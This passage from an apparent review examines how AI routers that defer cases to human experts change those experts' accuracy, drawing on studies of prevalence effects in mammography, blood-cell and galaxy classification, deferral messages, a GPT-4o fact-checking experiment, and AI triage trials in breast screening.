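Evans and colleagues describe a 2003 laboratory experiment in which Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Like d′, this area measures discriminability and ignores the threshold, so studies of radiologists that rely on it can seem to show no prevalence effect. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as they would if the threshold had moved. The 2003 result therefore agrees with the luggage experiments, which also found a stable d′.

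### A screening list in which half the women had cancer

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists a list with a far higher share of cancers than an ordinary screening list. They used 758 mammograms taken at a Stockholm hospital between 2010 and 2013, half from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy for two years.

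In Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flags it, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman. Three study radiologists repeated this procedure on the 758 mammograms without knowing how many showed cancer. Six weeks later, they did it again with help from a commercial AI system. The table compares the recall decisions with those made in the original screening and adds the results of Evans and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the sensitivity and specificity.

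| Readings | Cancers in the set being read | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues: original screening | Ordinary screening level | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Same mammograms, study radiologists | 50% | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.21 |
| Same mammograms, study radiologists with AI | 50% | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Evans and colleagues: clinic | About 1% | 70% | 80% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
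| Same mammograms, test session | 50% | 88% | 73% | 1.8 | −0.28 |

The original screeners cleared 373 of the 379 healthy women. The abstract gives this count as 323, but the results table has 373, which matches the stated 98%.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and subconsciously became readier to recall. The radiologists had clues that it was more common than usual. In the first session without AI, 75 of the 758 mammograms received the top suspicion score, "definitely malignant", in one of the two reading positions, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer in ordinary screening. However, the study did not compare early readings with late ones, which would have tested whether the change was gradual.

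A lower threshold explains only part of the result. If d′ had stayed at 2.4 and the threshold had fallen until sensitivity reached 81%, specificity would have been 94%. The study radiologists would have recalled about 23 healthy women, but they recalled 124. They also became worse at telling the two groups apart, with d′ falling from 2.4 to 1.3.

The study radiologists recalled 193 more women than the original screeners had and caught 75 more cancers. Recalling 193 women at random from the 520 that the original screeners had not recalled would have caught about 55, so the extra recalls were only moderately better than chance.

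The calculation of d′ assumes that the bell curves for healthy women and women with cancer have the same width. A single pair of curves could produce both results if the curve for women with cancer were 2.9 times as wide as the other. That is a large ratio, though the cancers in this set probably ranged from obvious masses to tumours barely visible at screening. If many of the cancers missed in the original screening were almost invisible, lowering the threshold would catch few of them and add many false alarms.

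Several other differences between the two readings could explain the fall in d′. The radiologists were different. The original screeners could see each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported, while the study radiologists saw neither these nor her earlier mammograms. The study radiologists took an average of 21 seconds to read each examination twice, and their decisions had no consequences for patients. The count also favored the original screeners, because it included every cancer they caught but only those missed cancers that came to light within two years.

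Results from the discussion stage suggest that the radiologists behaved differently when no patient was waiting. In the original screening, one or both readers flagged 17 healthy women, and discussion cleared 11 of them. In the study, the readers flagged 126 healthy women, and discussion cleared two. Discussion also dismissed 11 flagged cancers in the study, compared with nine in the original screening.

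The high prevalence itself probably did not cause the fall in d′, because Evans and colleagues' radiologists also went from a low prevalence to 50% and their d′ did not fall. Caruso and colleagues found no consistent change in d′ either. The two mammography studies agree on which way the threshold moved, and the missing patient information is the most likely reason d′ fell in one of them. A designer who applied the 81% and 67% to a routed list would probably underestimate the radiologists' accuracy, unless the routing software also withheld the earlier mammograms.

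The threshold can also move when prevalence stays the same. In the session with AI, the same radiologists read the same list with the AI's scores in view, and their threshold rose by about 0.4. The AI marked a mammogram as positive only if its score passed a cut-off chosen to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. By itself, it caught 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, and the radiologists moved towards those figures. In one reading position, they changed 66 of 321 positive readings to negative and 2 of 437 negative readings to positive. In the other, they changed 102 of 251 and 4 of 507. Between 31% and 38% of the changes to negative were wrong, and the radiologists caught 23 fewer cancers overall. The AI session always came second, so practice may have contributed to the improvement in specificity.

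### When the category widens instead

People sometimes lower their threshold when positives become rare, whereas in the luggage experiments they raised it. In a 2018 study by Levari and colleagues, observers judged whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. As the share of blue dots fell from half, observers began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. They also called more neutral faces threatening as threatening faces became rarer, and more borderline research proposals unethical as clearly unethical ones became rarer. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change.

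Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested whether feedback decides which way the threshold moves, and whether experts differ from novices, in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. A blast cell is an abnormal white blood cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Observers saw 748 images of single cells for two seconds each and judged whether each cell was a blast. Three specialists had graded the images from clearly normal to clearly blast, with many ambiguous ones in between. The analysis included 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them laboratory technologists.

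Each observer judged 360 images with feedback after every answer and 360 without. In both halves, blasts made up 50% of the first 120 images and 20% of the other 240. Nobody told them this.

With feedback, both novices and professionals raised their thresholds when blasts became rarer, though professionals raised theirs less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. Professionals who began without feedback had a threshold of 0.37 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%, on the same scale as the table above. For novices who began without feedback, the threshold fell from 0.04 to −0.09, a small shift in the direction Levari and colleagues found, but one that could be due to chance.

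Thresholds also carried over from one half of the experiment to the other. Novices who had just finished the 20% block with feedback began the next half, where blasts again made up 50% of images, with a threshold of 0.89. They got no feedback in that half and did not adjust during its first 120 images. Professionals in the same position started at 0.55 and did not adjust either. Even professionals who began the experiment without feedback leaned towards "normal" from the start, which Lyu and colleagues think may reflect habits from work where blasts are rare. An expert who moves from an ordinary caseload to a deferred one may also keep the old threshold for some time.

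Feedback matters because it tells people how common the targets are. Someone who mostly says "no" and is told this is usually right learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, the same person could conclude either that targets are rare or that their own threshold is too strict. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that people try to keep their misses and false alarms in balance. When blasts become rare, most of the errors that feedback reveals are false alarms, so people become more reluctant to say "blast".

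### Galaxies that a router deferred

Pesenti and colleagues designed their galaxy study to imitate the work of a person who classifies the cases a router defers. They used images that a trained router had deferred, leaving out poor-quality ones and those on which fewer than 60% of the original annotators had agreed. They told participants that an AI model had judged it safer or better to involve a human for these images. Participants read definitions of the two classes, saw six examples of each and practised on four images. The most accurate participants could win a bonus, but nobody received feedback or learned what share of the images showed smooth galaxies.

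The researchers recruited 300 people online, excluded the 74 who had left the browser tab more than once, and randomly assigned participants to the three mixes of galaxies. The table compares accuracy on smooth galaxies, given earlier, with accuracy on non-smooth galaxies. Two of the non-smooth figures are calculated from the published overall averages, and the last three rows are calculated from the first two rows.

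| | 90% smooth | 50% smooth | 10% smooth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on smooth galaxies | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | 86% | about 78% | about 65% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Threshold for answering "smooth" | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Share of answers that were "smooth" | 57% | 47% | 40% |

People classifying galaxies were less accurate on whichever class was more common, the opposite of what the prevalence effect predicts. Their ability to tell the classes apart changed little, but they needed more evidence to say "smooth" when most of the galaxies were smooth. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced set and about 65% with the two unbalanced ones, where always choosing the more common class would have scored 90%.

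Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the cause is the test-taker's effect. Students in multiple-choice exams expect the correct answers to be spread evenly, and may change a correct answer because it would make the fourth "A" in a row. The last row of the table fits this idea. The true share of smooth galaxies ranged from 90% to 10%, but the share of "smooth" answers ranged only from 57% to 40%, as if people were trying to balance the two answers. The 12 examples, six from each class, may have encouraged them to expect an even split.

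For more direct evidence, Pesenti and colleagues examined the points where participants switched from one answer to the other. In the unbalanced sets, but not the balanced one, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. They call this result exploratory and inconclusive, and it is weaker than it looks, because the same pattern would arise if people judged every galaxy independently. When 90% of the galaxies are smooth, long runs are mostly runs of "smooth", so the switch that ends one is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong because non-smooth galaxies are rare. If participants had the accuracies in the table and past answers had no effect, a switch would be right 64% of the time after a run of one and 43% after a run of five. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences between images, which may remove some of this artefact.

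Prevalence-induced concept change would also produce the results in the table. When smooth galaxies were rare, people called more of the ambiguous ones smooth, just as observers in Levari and colleagues' experiment called more ambiguous dots blue when blue dots became rare. But the share of blue dots fell over time in that experiment, while the mix of galaxies here was constant and accuracy did not change from the first 50 images to the last 50. Participants seem to have started with a leaning towards equal numbers or developed one very quickly. Either way, they did not know what share of the images was smooth and behaved as if it were closer to half than it was.

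### Why the studies disagree

The next table lists the main results by what the observers could know about prevalence.

| Study | Who judged | Source of knowledge about prevalence | Threshold for a class when it is rarer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evans and colleagues | Radiologists | Clinical experience | Higher |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Radiologists | Clinical experience, and many obvious cancers in the list | Higher |
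| Lyu and colleagues, with feedback | Novices and laboratory professionals | Feedback after every answer | Higher |
| Lyu and colleagues, without feedback | The same people | Their own answers | No reliable change |
| Levari and colleagues, without feedback | Observers judging colours, faces and proposals | Their own answers | Lower |
| Pesenti and colleagues | Members of the public | Their own answers | Lower |

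Feedback has the best experimental support as an explanation, because Lyu and colleagues tested the same people with and without it. Caruso and colleagues also found that the threshold shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people either raised their thresholds when disease was rare or lowered them slightly, depending on feedback.

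Thresholds can also rise without feedback. The radiologists in the hospital had no immediate feedback and still missed more cancers at low prevalence, but they already knew that cancer is rare in screening. In an earlier experiment with blood cells, Trueblood and colleagues told observers the prevalence before each block and gave no feedback, and thresholds again rose when blasts were rare. In all these cases, people had some reliable information about how common the positives were. Where they had none, thresholds did not change or moved the other way.

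Expertise seems to affect the size of the change more than its direction. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in professionals as in novices, with smaller shifts. Trueblood and colleagues found that prevalence may affect the two groups differently. In their model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "blast" or "normal". For novices, prevalence mainly changed the starting point, as if they were leaning towards an answer before seeing the cell. For experts, it mainly changed how they weighed what they saw. Both changes appear as a shifted threshold in signal detection theory. The only experts tested on an unfamiliar caseload without feedback, the laboratory professionals, did not shift reliably in either direction, so experts in those conditions might still behave like the galaxy participants.

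The type of task probably matters too. In a detection task, such as looking for a gun in a suitcase, the searcher may never look at the gun, but there is little doubt about what counts as one. In a classification task, such as sorting galaxies, the galaxy is always in the centre of the image, and the difficulty is where to draw the line between classes. The category widened most clearly in classification tasks with vague boundaries, such as "blue" or "unethical". But classification alone cannot be the cause, because thresholds rose in another classification task, judging blood cells, when people received feedback. Reading a mammogram involves both detection and classification, since the radiologist must find the patch and then decide whether it is suspicious enough.

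Radiologists who know that cancer is rare in screening will probably start with a high threshold for reporting it, and they may not learn that an AI router has tripled the share of cancers on their list. They also hear about their false alarms but seldom about cancers they missed. If people adjust their thresholds to balance the errors they hear about, this feedback would push the threshold up, even though the best threshold for the new list is lower.

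When the model and the expert are unsure of the same cases, a given shift in the expert's threshold would also change a larger share of answers on deferred cases than on ordinary ones. The shift changes answers only on cases whose evidence lies between the old threshold and the new one. The expert finds these cases borderline, and the router sends the expert a higher proportion of them than the ordinary caseload contains.

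## Effort, and what experts infer from being asked

A router also leaves experts fewer cases to read, so they can spend longer on each. They may also know that a model declined to decide these cases, and draw conclusions from that. The extra time and this knowledge can each make an expert judge the same case differently, so both are part of the response effect.

### Redeploying the effort that automation frees

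In the model by Raghu and colleagues, human error $f(x,k)$ depends on the effort $k$, which can mean the number of doctors who look at a case or the total time they give it. Let $g(x)$ be the algorithm's error on the case and $B$ the total effort available. A planner picks a set $S$ of cases for the algorithm, leaves the remaining set $T$ to people, and gives each case in $T$ an effort $k_x$, so as to minimise

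$$\sum_{x\in S}g(x)+\sum_{x\in T}f(x,k_x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{x\in T}k_x\le B.$$

The optimal rule in learning to defer treats each case separately. Here the cases depend on one another, because each case the algorithm handles leaves the expert more effort for the rest.

The best allocation is hard to find because nobody knows $f$ precisely, so Raghu and colleagues give every deferred case the same effort. If there is enough effort to grade every photograph $c$ times and the router defers a share $\beta$ of them, each deferred photograph gets $c/\beta$ grades. The algorithm then handles the photographs on which $f(x,c/\beta)-g(x)$ is largest.

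In the earlier example, the router defers 150 ambiguous cases and 50 plain ones out of 1,000. Without a router, one expert reads each case, for a total of 1,000 readings. With a router, the same 1,000 readings would allow five for each deferred case. The table shows how often the majority of the five readings is right if each expert is right on 70% of the ambiguous cases and 95% of the plain ones.

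| Readings of each deferred case | Ambiguous cases | Plain cases | All 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 70% | 95% | 76.3% |
| Five, with independent errors | 83.7% | 99.9% | 87.7% |
| Five, with half the ambiguous cases hard for everyone | 74.6% | 99.9% | 80.9% |

In the bottom row, each expert is right on 90% of the easier half of the ambiguous cases and 50% of the harder half, so the average is still 70%. Extra readings remove nearly all the errors in the easier half but none in the harder half, so shared difficulty limits what extra effort can achieve.

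Splitting the readings unevenly, with three for each plain case, five for each of 100 ambiguous cases and seven for each of the other 50, would raise accuracy from 87.7% to 88.5%.

The effort available can also change which cases the router should defer. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the ambiguous cases. That is better than a single expert but worse than five independent experts together, so the router should leave these cases to the model if each can get only one reading, and defer them if each can get five.

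The calculation assumes that the freed effort goes back into the deferred cases. Raghu and colleagues' estimate that routing lowers errors on retinal photographs to about 3.5% makes the same assumption. They simulated extra effort by combining more of the grades that doctors had already given each deferred photograph. They note that a single doctor could instead spend longer on each one, but they could not measure from their data how much that would help. A hospital that used the freed time to cut staff or take on other work would get the accuracy in the top row of the table.

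People who review cases also decide how much effort to put in. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this choice in a mathematical model without experimental data. A worker with limited capacity shares every project with an AI system and chooses how much effort to give each. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better system leads them to put less effort into each project and take on more projects, and total output rises. A worker who overrates the system reduces their effort too much, and over some range a better system lowers total output. The result does not carry over directly to routing, because the worker shares every project with the AI instead of receiving only those it declined. But even the well-informed worker uses the saved effort to take on more projects, whereas Raghu and colleagues assume that it goes into more care over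 the difficult ones.

### Telling people that a model deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested whether people judge a case differently when they know a model deferred it. They asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 wildlife photographs, all deferred by the router, contained an animal. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions, in which the screen showed the model's prediction, a note that the model had deferred, both or neither. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the published averages.

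| | No mention of deferral | Note that the model deferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

Every photograph appeared in all four conditions, so case selection cannot explain the 3.5-point gain in the top row. People were more accurate when told about the deferral and less accurate when shown the prediction.

The gain is small compared with the drop that selection probably caused. In the stored labels, single volunteers were right on 96.1% of photographs, while the participants who saw deferred photographs without a message were right on 58.4%. Selection does not explain the whole gap, because these were different people and Bondi and colleagues had chosen the 80 photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them. At their chosen deferral rate of 1%, a 3.5-point gain on the deferred photographs would add only about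 0.035 points to the whole system's accuracy.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the note as a sign that the photograph was difficult and so concentrated harder. They did not record how long people took, so this is a conjecture. Two specialists who worked with the photographs also took the survey, and both did better when they knew the AI had deferred, though two people are too few to say much about experts.

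Even the participants who saw no message had heard about the model and practised on ten examples with its help. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the message, not the whole difference between working with and without a router.

Clinicians did worse in one respect after a similar message. Jabbour and colleagues found a drop in sensitivity, with clinicians missing 42% of the conditions that needed treatment when the system said it was abstaining, up from 31% without AI. For each patient, clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were contributing to the respiratory failure, and each condition had its own treatment.

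The system could abstain on one condition while showing its scores for the others. When it abstained, the screen showed "the model defers to you". Although the clinicians had to confirm before starting that this did not mean the model predicted the condition was absent, they still missed more conditions.

Another group of clinicians saw all the predictions, including the wrong ones. They missed 41% of the conditions that needed treatment and treated 55% of the cases that didn't. Hiding the misleading predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about 40%, its level without AI, but did not reduce the misses.

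The clinicians rated the cases as more difficult when the system abstained, with an average of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI. This fits the first half of Bondi and colleagues' explanation, that people infer difficulty from a deferral, but the clinicians did not become more accurate.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld diagnosis as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. The diagnoses on the screen may also have come to mind more easily than the ones the system withheld. In an exploratory analysis, misses rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the cause. Training level alone is unlikely to explain the difference,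 because misses rose about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

Several differences between the experiments could explain why the message helped in one and hurt in the other:

- **What else was on the screen.** A wildlife photograph posed one question, and where the prediction was hidden, a deferral left the participant with nothing to rely on but the image. The clinicians could still see the model's scores for the patient's other conditions, so over-reliance on those may have contributed to the misses.
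- **The comparison.** Bondi and colleagues compared people who saw the note with people who did not, and all of them worked with an AI system. Jabbour and colleagues compared abstention with no AI at all, and the patients without AI always came first.
- **The measure.** Bondi and colleagues reported accuracy on a balanced set of photographs. A shift in threshold can leave that figure almost unchanged while misses rise and false alarms fall, so their participants may also have missed more animals.
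- **The scope for effort.** Someone who looks longer at a photograph may spot a distant animal. The clinicians had a fixed set of notes and test results, and more time with them may not have settled the diagnosis.

One plausible cause is that the other scores on the screen drew clinicians' attention away from the conditions on which the system abstained. But even with no other scores in view, clinicians could also have read an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so the cause remains uncertain. The galaxy study by Pesenti and colleagues doesn't identify the cause either, because everyone in it received the same message about why a human was involved.

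*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI, reports that Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that delegation by an AI system improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it. The review links the higher satisfaction to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task. If awareness made no difference, performance probably improved because of which cases the system delegated. A system that delegates what people are good at produces a positive selection effect without having to tell them.

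### Accuracy as a function of a stated probability

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to predict how people will respond to a router before anyone builds it. The figures here come from the August 2026 version. In their setting, each case is a statement, either true or false, and an AI system estimates the probability that it is true. The estimates are calibrated, so 70% of the statements rated 0.7 are true.

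They define $V(x)$ as the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that its probability of being true is $x$. Here $x$ is a number between 0 and 1, and not the case itself as in earlier formulas. If the AI system decides the statement, its chance of being right is $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. A person should therefore decide when

$$V(x)\ge\max\{x,\,1-x\},$$

and the AI system should decide otherwise.

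Their central assumption is that $V$ does not depend on the policy, meaning the rule for which statements to automate and what to tell people about the others. Suppose a person learns that a statement has a 57% chance of being true. Under the assumption, the person is equally accurate whether that number is the system's estimate for that statement or the share of true statements among all those deferred. One experiment that shows people the system's probabilities is then enough to predict the accuracy of every possible policy.

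The assumption allows people to try less hard at 95% than at 50%, as long as their effort depends only on the stated probability. It also allows them to change their threshold when the share of true statements on their list changes. If a router defers a set of statements without showing the system's estimates, and people know what share of the set is true, their accuracy on it is $V$ evaluated at that share.

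The assumption fails when people and the AI system find the same cases hard. In the extreme case, where a person knows exactly what the system knows, that person is right half the time on statements the system puts at 0.5. If the system is instead certain about every statement on a list, and half of them are true, the person again hears "50%" but is right every time. The assumption is therefore least safe where the cases that are hard for the system and for the expert overlap most, as they may in some medical tasks.

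### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on nearly 42,000 statements drawn from Wikipedia, 65.4% of them true. The AI system was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. Participants recruited online estimated the probability that each statement was true. They could search the web, and after each answer they learned whether the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

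The estimate of $V$ comes from July 2024, when 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI system's probability on the screen. They were right on 73.5% of the statements, and the system was right on 73.3%. People beat the system where it put the probability between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, for example, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow the system.

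A person who combined the two sources of information perfectly would never do worse than the AI system alone, because they could always copy it. The participants did worse mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the system's estimate properly would add only 0.1.

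In September 2024, another 2,000 people tested the policies that the estimate of $V$ had suggested. Each judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People decide everything and know only that 65% of statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI system's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| The AI system decides confident cases, and people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
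| The AI system decides confident cases, and people see only the share of true statements in the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

The predictions for the two routing policies were within 0.2 points. Showing people the system's estimate on the deferred statements added almost nothing, because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

The largest prediction error, 1.6 points, was for the policy with no AI help. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements on which the system is confident are also a little easier for people, which slightly breaks their assumption. The correlation between people's unaided estimates and the system's was low, at 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. Where the two are more closely related, as they were for the short-story questions, the predictions could be much less accurate.

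### How much effort people withdrew

The experiment also recorded time, which Bondi and colleagues did not. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI system was certain it was true than when the system put the probability at 0.5. On average, showing the system's probabilities cut the time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and the share of statements for which people reported using an outside source from 69% to 63%.

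Nearly all the reduction in time came on statements where the system was confident. When it put the probability between 0.25 and 0.75, people who saw the estimate spent only about one second less than people who did not, a difference within the margin of error. They also used outside sources slightly less often. People who could see that the system was unsure worked no harder than people who saw no estimate. This counts against the idea that a deferral message makes people concentrate more, although seeing a probability is different from being told that the model has deferred.

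To measure how much the lost effort reduced accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only their own information. That rate fell by 0.1 points overall, too little to distinguish from zero. It fell by 2.7 points (standard error 1.3) on statements that the system considered very likely to be false, which a router would automate anyway.

The experiment does not show whether people spend the time automation frees on the deferred cases. Each participant judged eight statements under every policy, so automation never reduced the number anyone had to judge. The published averages imply that people who saw the system's estimates spent about 44 seconds on each statement when they decided only the deferred ones, almost the same as when they decided all of them.

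### What people infer from the make-up of the list

An appendix to the working paper compares this method with the usual approach in learning to defer, which treats people's accuracy on each case as fixed. Among routers that can automate only "true" verdicts, the best one automates statements that the AI system gives a probability above 0.58 of being true. It leaves the rest to people without showing them the AI system's estimate. People were right on 61.2% of these remaining statements when they judged them as part of the full set. The estimate of $V$ predicts 65.3% with the router running, because people would know that their list contained fewer true statements.

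This is a response effect of about 4 points in the expert's favour. Agarwal and colleagues did not run this router, so the figure is only a prediction. They did test the same idea with a policy in which people made every decision and saw one of three numbers, depending on the AI system's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The table compares people's accuracy on each group of statements with and without the number.

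| AI system's estimate | Share of true statements, as people saw it | Accuracy when people knew only the overall share | Accuracy when people saw the group's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.40 | 24% | 61% | 73% |
| 0.40 to 0.68 | 57% | 64% | about 64% |
| 0.68 or above | 81% | 74% | 78% |

The effect was large where the share of true statements was far from the overall 65%, and close to zero where it was similar. A router based on confidence would send people the middle group, where their accuracy without AI help was about 5 points lower than on the full set (64% versus 68.9%) because of selection. Telling them the group's share of true statements made almost no further difference, so a designer who reran the router on old answers would have predicted their accuracy correctly.

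A router that changes prevalence a lot, such as a rule-out device in breast screening, is more like the top row. But the gain there depends on people knowing the new prevalence. The participants saw it on the screen and got feedback after every answer, and thresholds move in the right direction most reliably when people get feedback. An expert who isn't told about the change might do no better than the fixed-accuracy figure.

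### What people add when the model improves

Because $V$ describes people and not the AI system, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate how well routing would work with a newer model without running another experiment. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as a frontier model as of mid-2026, and gave it web access. Sol alone correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements.

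With Sol, the best policy would still defer 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Routing would raise accuracy over full automation by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o. On the deferred statements alone, the gain would be about 3 points with Sol and 5 with GPT-4o. Most of the statements deferred with Sol lie near the edge of the range where people beat the model. If people saw Sol's estimates and decided every statement, accuracy would be 83.0%, 3.4 points lower than Sol alone.

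These figures assume that people respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. This assumption is too optimistic if the statements that still get uncertain estimates from Sol are also the ones people find hardest. Lalor and colleagues found that more complex networks agreed better with people about difficulty, which is weak evidence for this. Sol also outputs its probabilities as text and seems to round them, which adds noise and could make routing look less useful than it is.

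Some of the model's remaining errors are due to the answer key. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12. If the same proportion held across all such disagreements, Sol's true error rate would be nearer 5% than 14%, and a gain of 0.4 points would be too small to distinguish from mistakes in the key.

The participants were also members of the public, and an expert's $V$ could have a different shape. In an earlier experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and other co-authors found that the radiologists gave the AI system's information too little weight but did not overrate their own. The designer of a radiology router would need to estimate $V$ from radiologists, by recording their accuracy on scans when they can see the model's probability.

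## AI triage in screening programmes: simulated and measured results

The largest tests of routing come from breast screening. Early evidence on AI triage came mostly from simulations, but programmes in Sweden, Germany and Spain have since used it on real patients. Their results differ from the simulated ones in a consistent direction.

### Reusing stored readings

In a simulation, researchers run the model on past cases that experts judged before any router existed. The model decides the cases it would have kept, and the researchers reuse the expert's original answer for every deferred case. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* did this with 14,772 women from a screening trial in Malmö, Sweden, in which radiologists had worked without AI. To simulate a single reader under triage, the researchers used the first original reader's decision.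 Under their plan, radiologists would read low-risk women's exams on a flat image computed from a 3D scan. Nobody had read such images in the trial, so the researchers used the readings of ordinary mammograms instead.

In the notation used earlier, the simulated accuracy of the whole system is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{h(X)=Y\}\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[r(X)\,a_0(X)\big].$$

A running system's accuracy depends on $a_r$, whereas the simulation uses $a_0$, so the two results differ by the share of cases deferred times the response effect. The simulation includes the whole selection effect, because it uses the expert's real answers to the deferred cases, but it sets the response effect to zero. In the example of 1,000 cases, where the router deferred 20% and the response effect lowered the expert's accuracy on those cases by 3 points, a simulation would overstate the system's accuracy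 by 0.6 points.

If the router can only clear women, the simulated programme uses a subset of the original readings, so it cannot find cancers that the radiologists missed or add false alarms.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) tested Transpara, a commercial system that scores each exam from 1 (lowest risk) to 10, on 13,896 exams that two radiologists had each read independently. These included 949 cancers found at screening and 305 interval cancers, diagnosed between one screening round and the next. If exams with scores of 1 to 5 had been left unread, radiologists would have read 54% fewer exams and missed 15 of the 949 cancers found at screening (1.6%). They would also have skipped 39% of the exams that a reader had flagged and a consensus meeting had then cleared. About 9% of the sample had cancer, but the radiologists had read the exams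 during routine screening, so this high prevalence could not have influenced them, unlike in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, where it may have.

The system gave 231 of the 305 interval cancers a score of 6 or more, including 122 that got the top score. The router would have sent all 231 to a radiologist. The simulation still counts them as missed because the original screening missed them, but a radiologist with a shorter list, or with a mark on the suspicious area, might have found some of them.

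Some simulated systems can find extra cancers because they can recall women whom radiologists have cleared. A 2020 Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues included 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 healthy women. According to *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, the software cleared women below one threshold without a radiologist and sent women above another to further assessment, even if two radiologists had cleared them. The researchers concluded that the software could halve the workload and find many cancers that the radiologists had missed. In a Danish simulation, software cleared the low-risk exams and recalled the most suspicious ones outright. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that this reduced reading by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, with sensitivity no worse than the radiologists'.

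Leibig and colleagues (2022) tested a method they call decision referral, in which software decides the exams it confidently classifies as normal or suspicious and refers the rest to a radiologist. Leibig works for Vara, the company that makes the software, and Health Imaging reports that the data came from 1,193,197 mammography studies. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, an average radiologist reading alone had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. The software alone was worse on both, at 84.6% and 91.3%, but the combination reached 89.8% and 94.4%. The combined system triaged 63% of the exams as normal.

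Screening had already found every cancer in that test, so the software would have received no credit for spotting a tumour that both original readers had overlooked.

### A trial that relied on the readers' response

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. It used the same version of Transpara as Koch and colleagues. The model's score only determined how many radiologists read each exam (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Exams with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and the 7.2% with a score of 10 went to two.

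AI-supported screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), and standard reading found 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000). The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 1,110 recalls, of which 772 were false positives, and the standard group had 1,027, of which 765 were false positives. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

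The Norwegian data allow a rough simulation of the same rule. Only 69 of the 949 cancers found at screening had scores below 10, and in 21 of those 69 only one of the two radiologists had flagged the exam. A single reader would on average have missed about half of the 21, or 1% of all the cancers, whereas the trial measured a 29% gain in detection.

Unlike the Norwegian radiologists, those in the trial saw each exam's risk score in the worklist and on the monitor while they read. For exams with a score of 8 or more, they then switched on the software's marks on suspicious areas. Their instructions were to recall the riskiest 1% of exams unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

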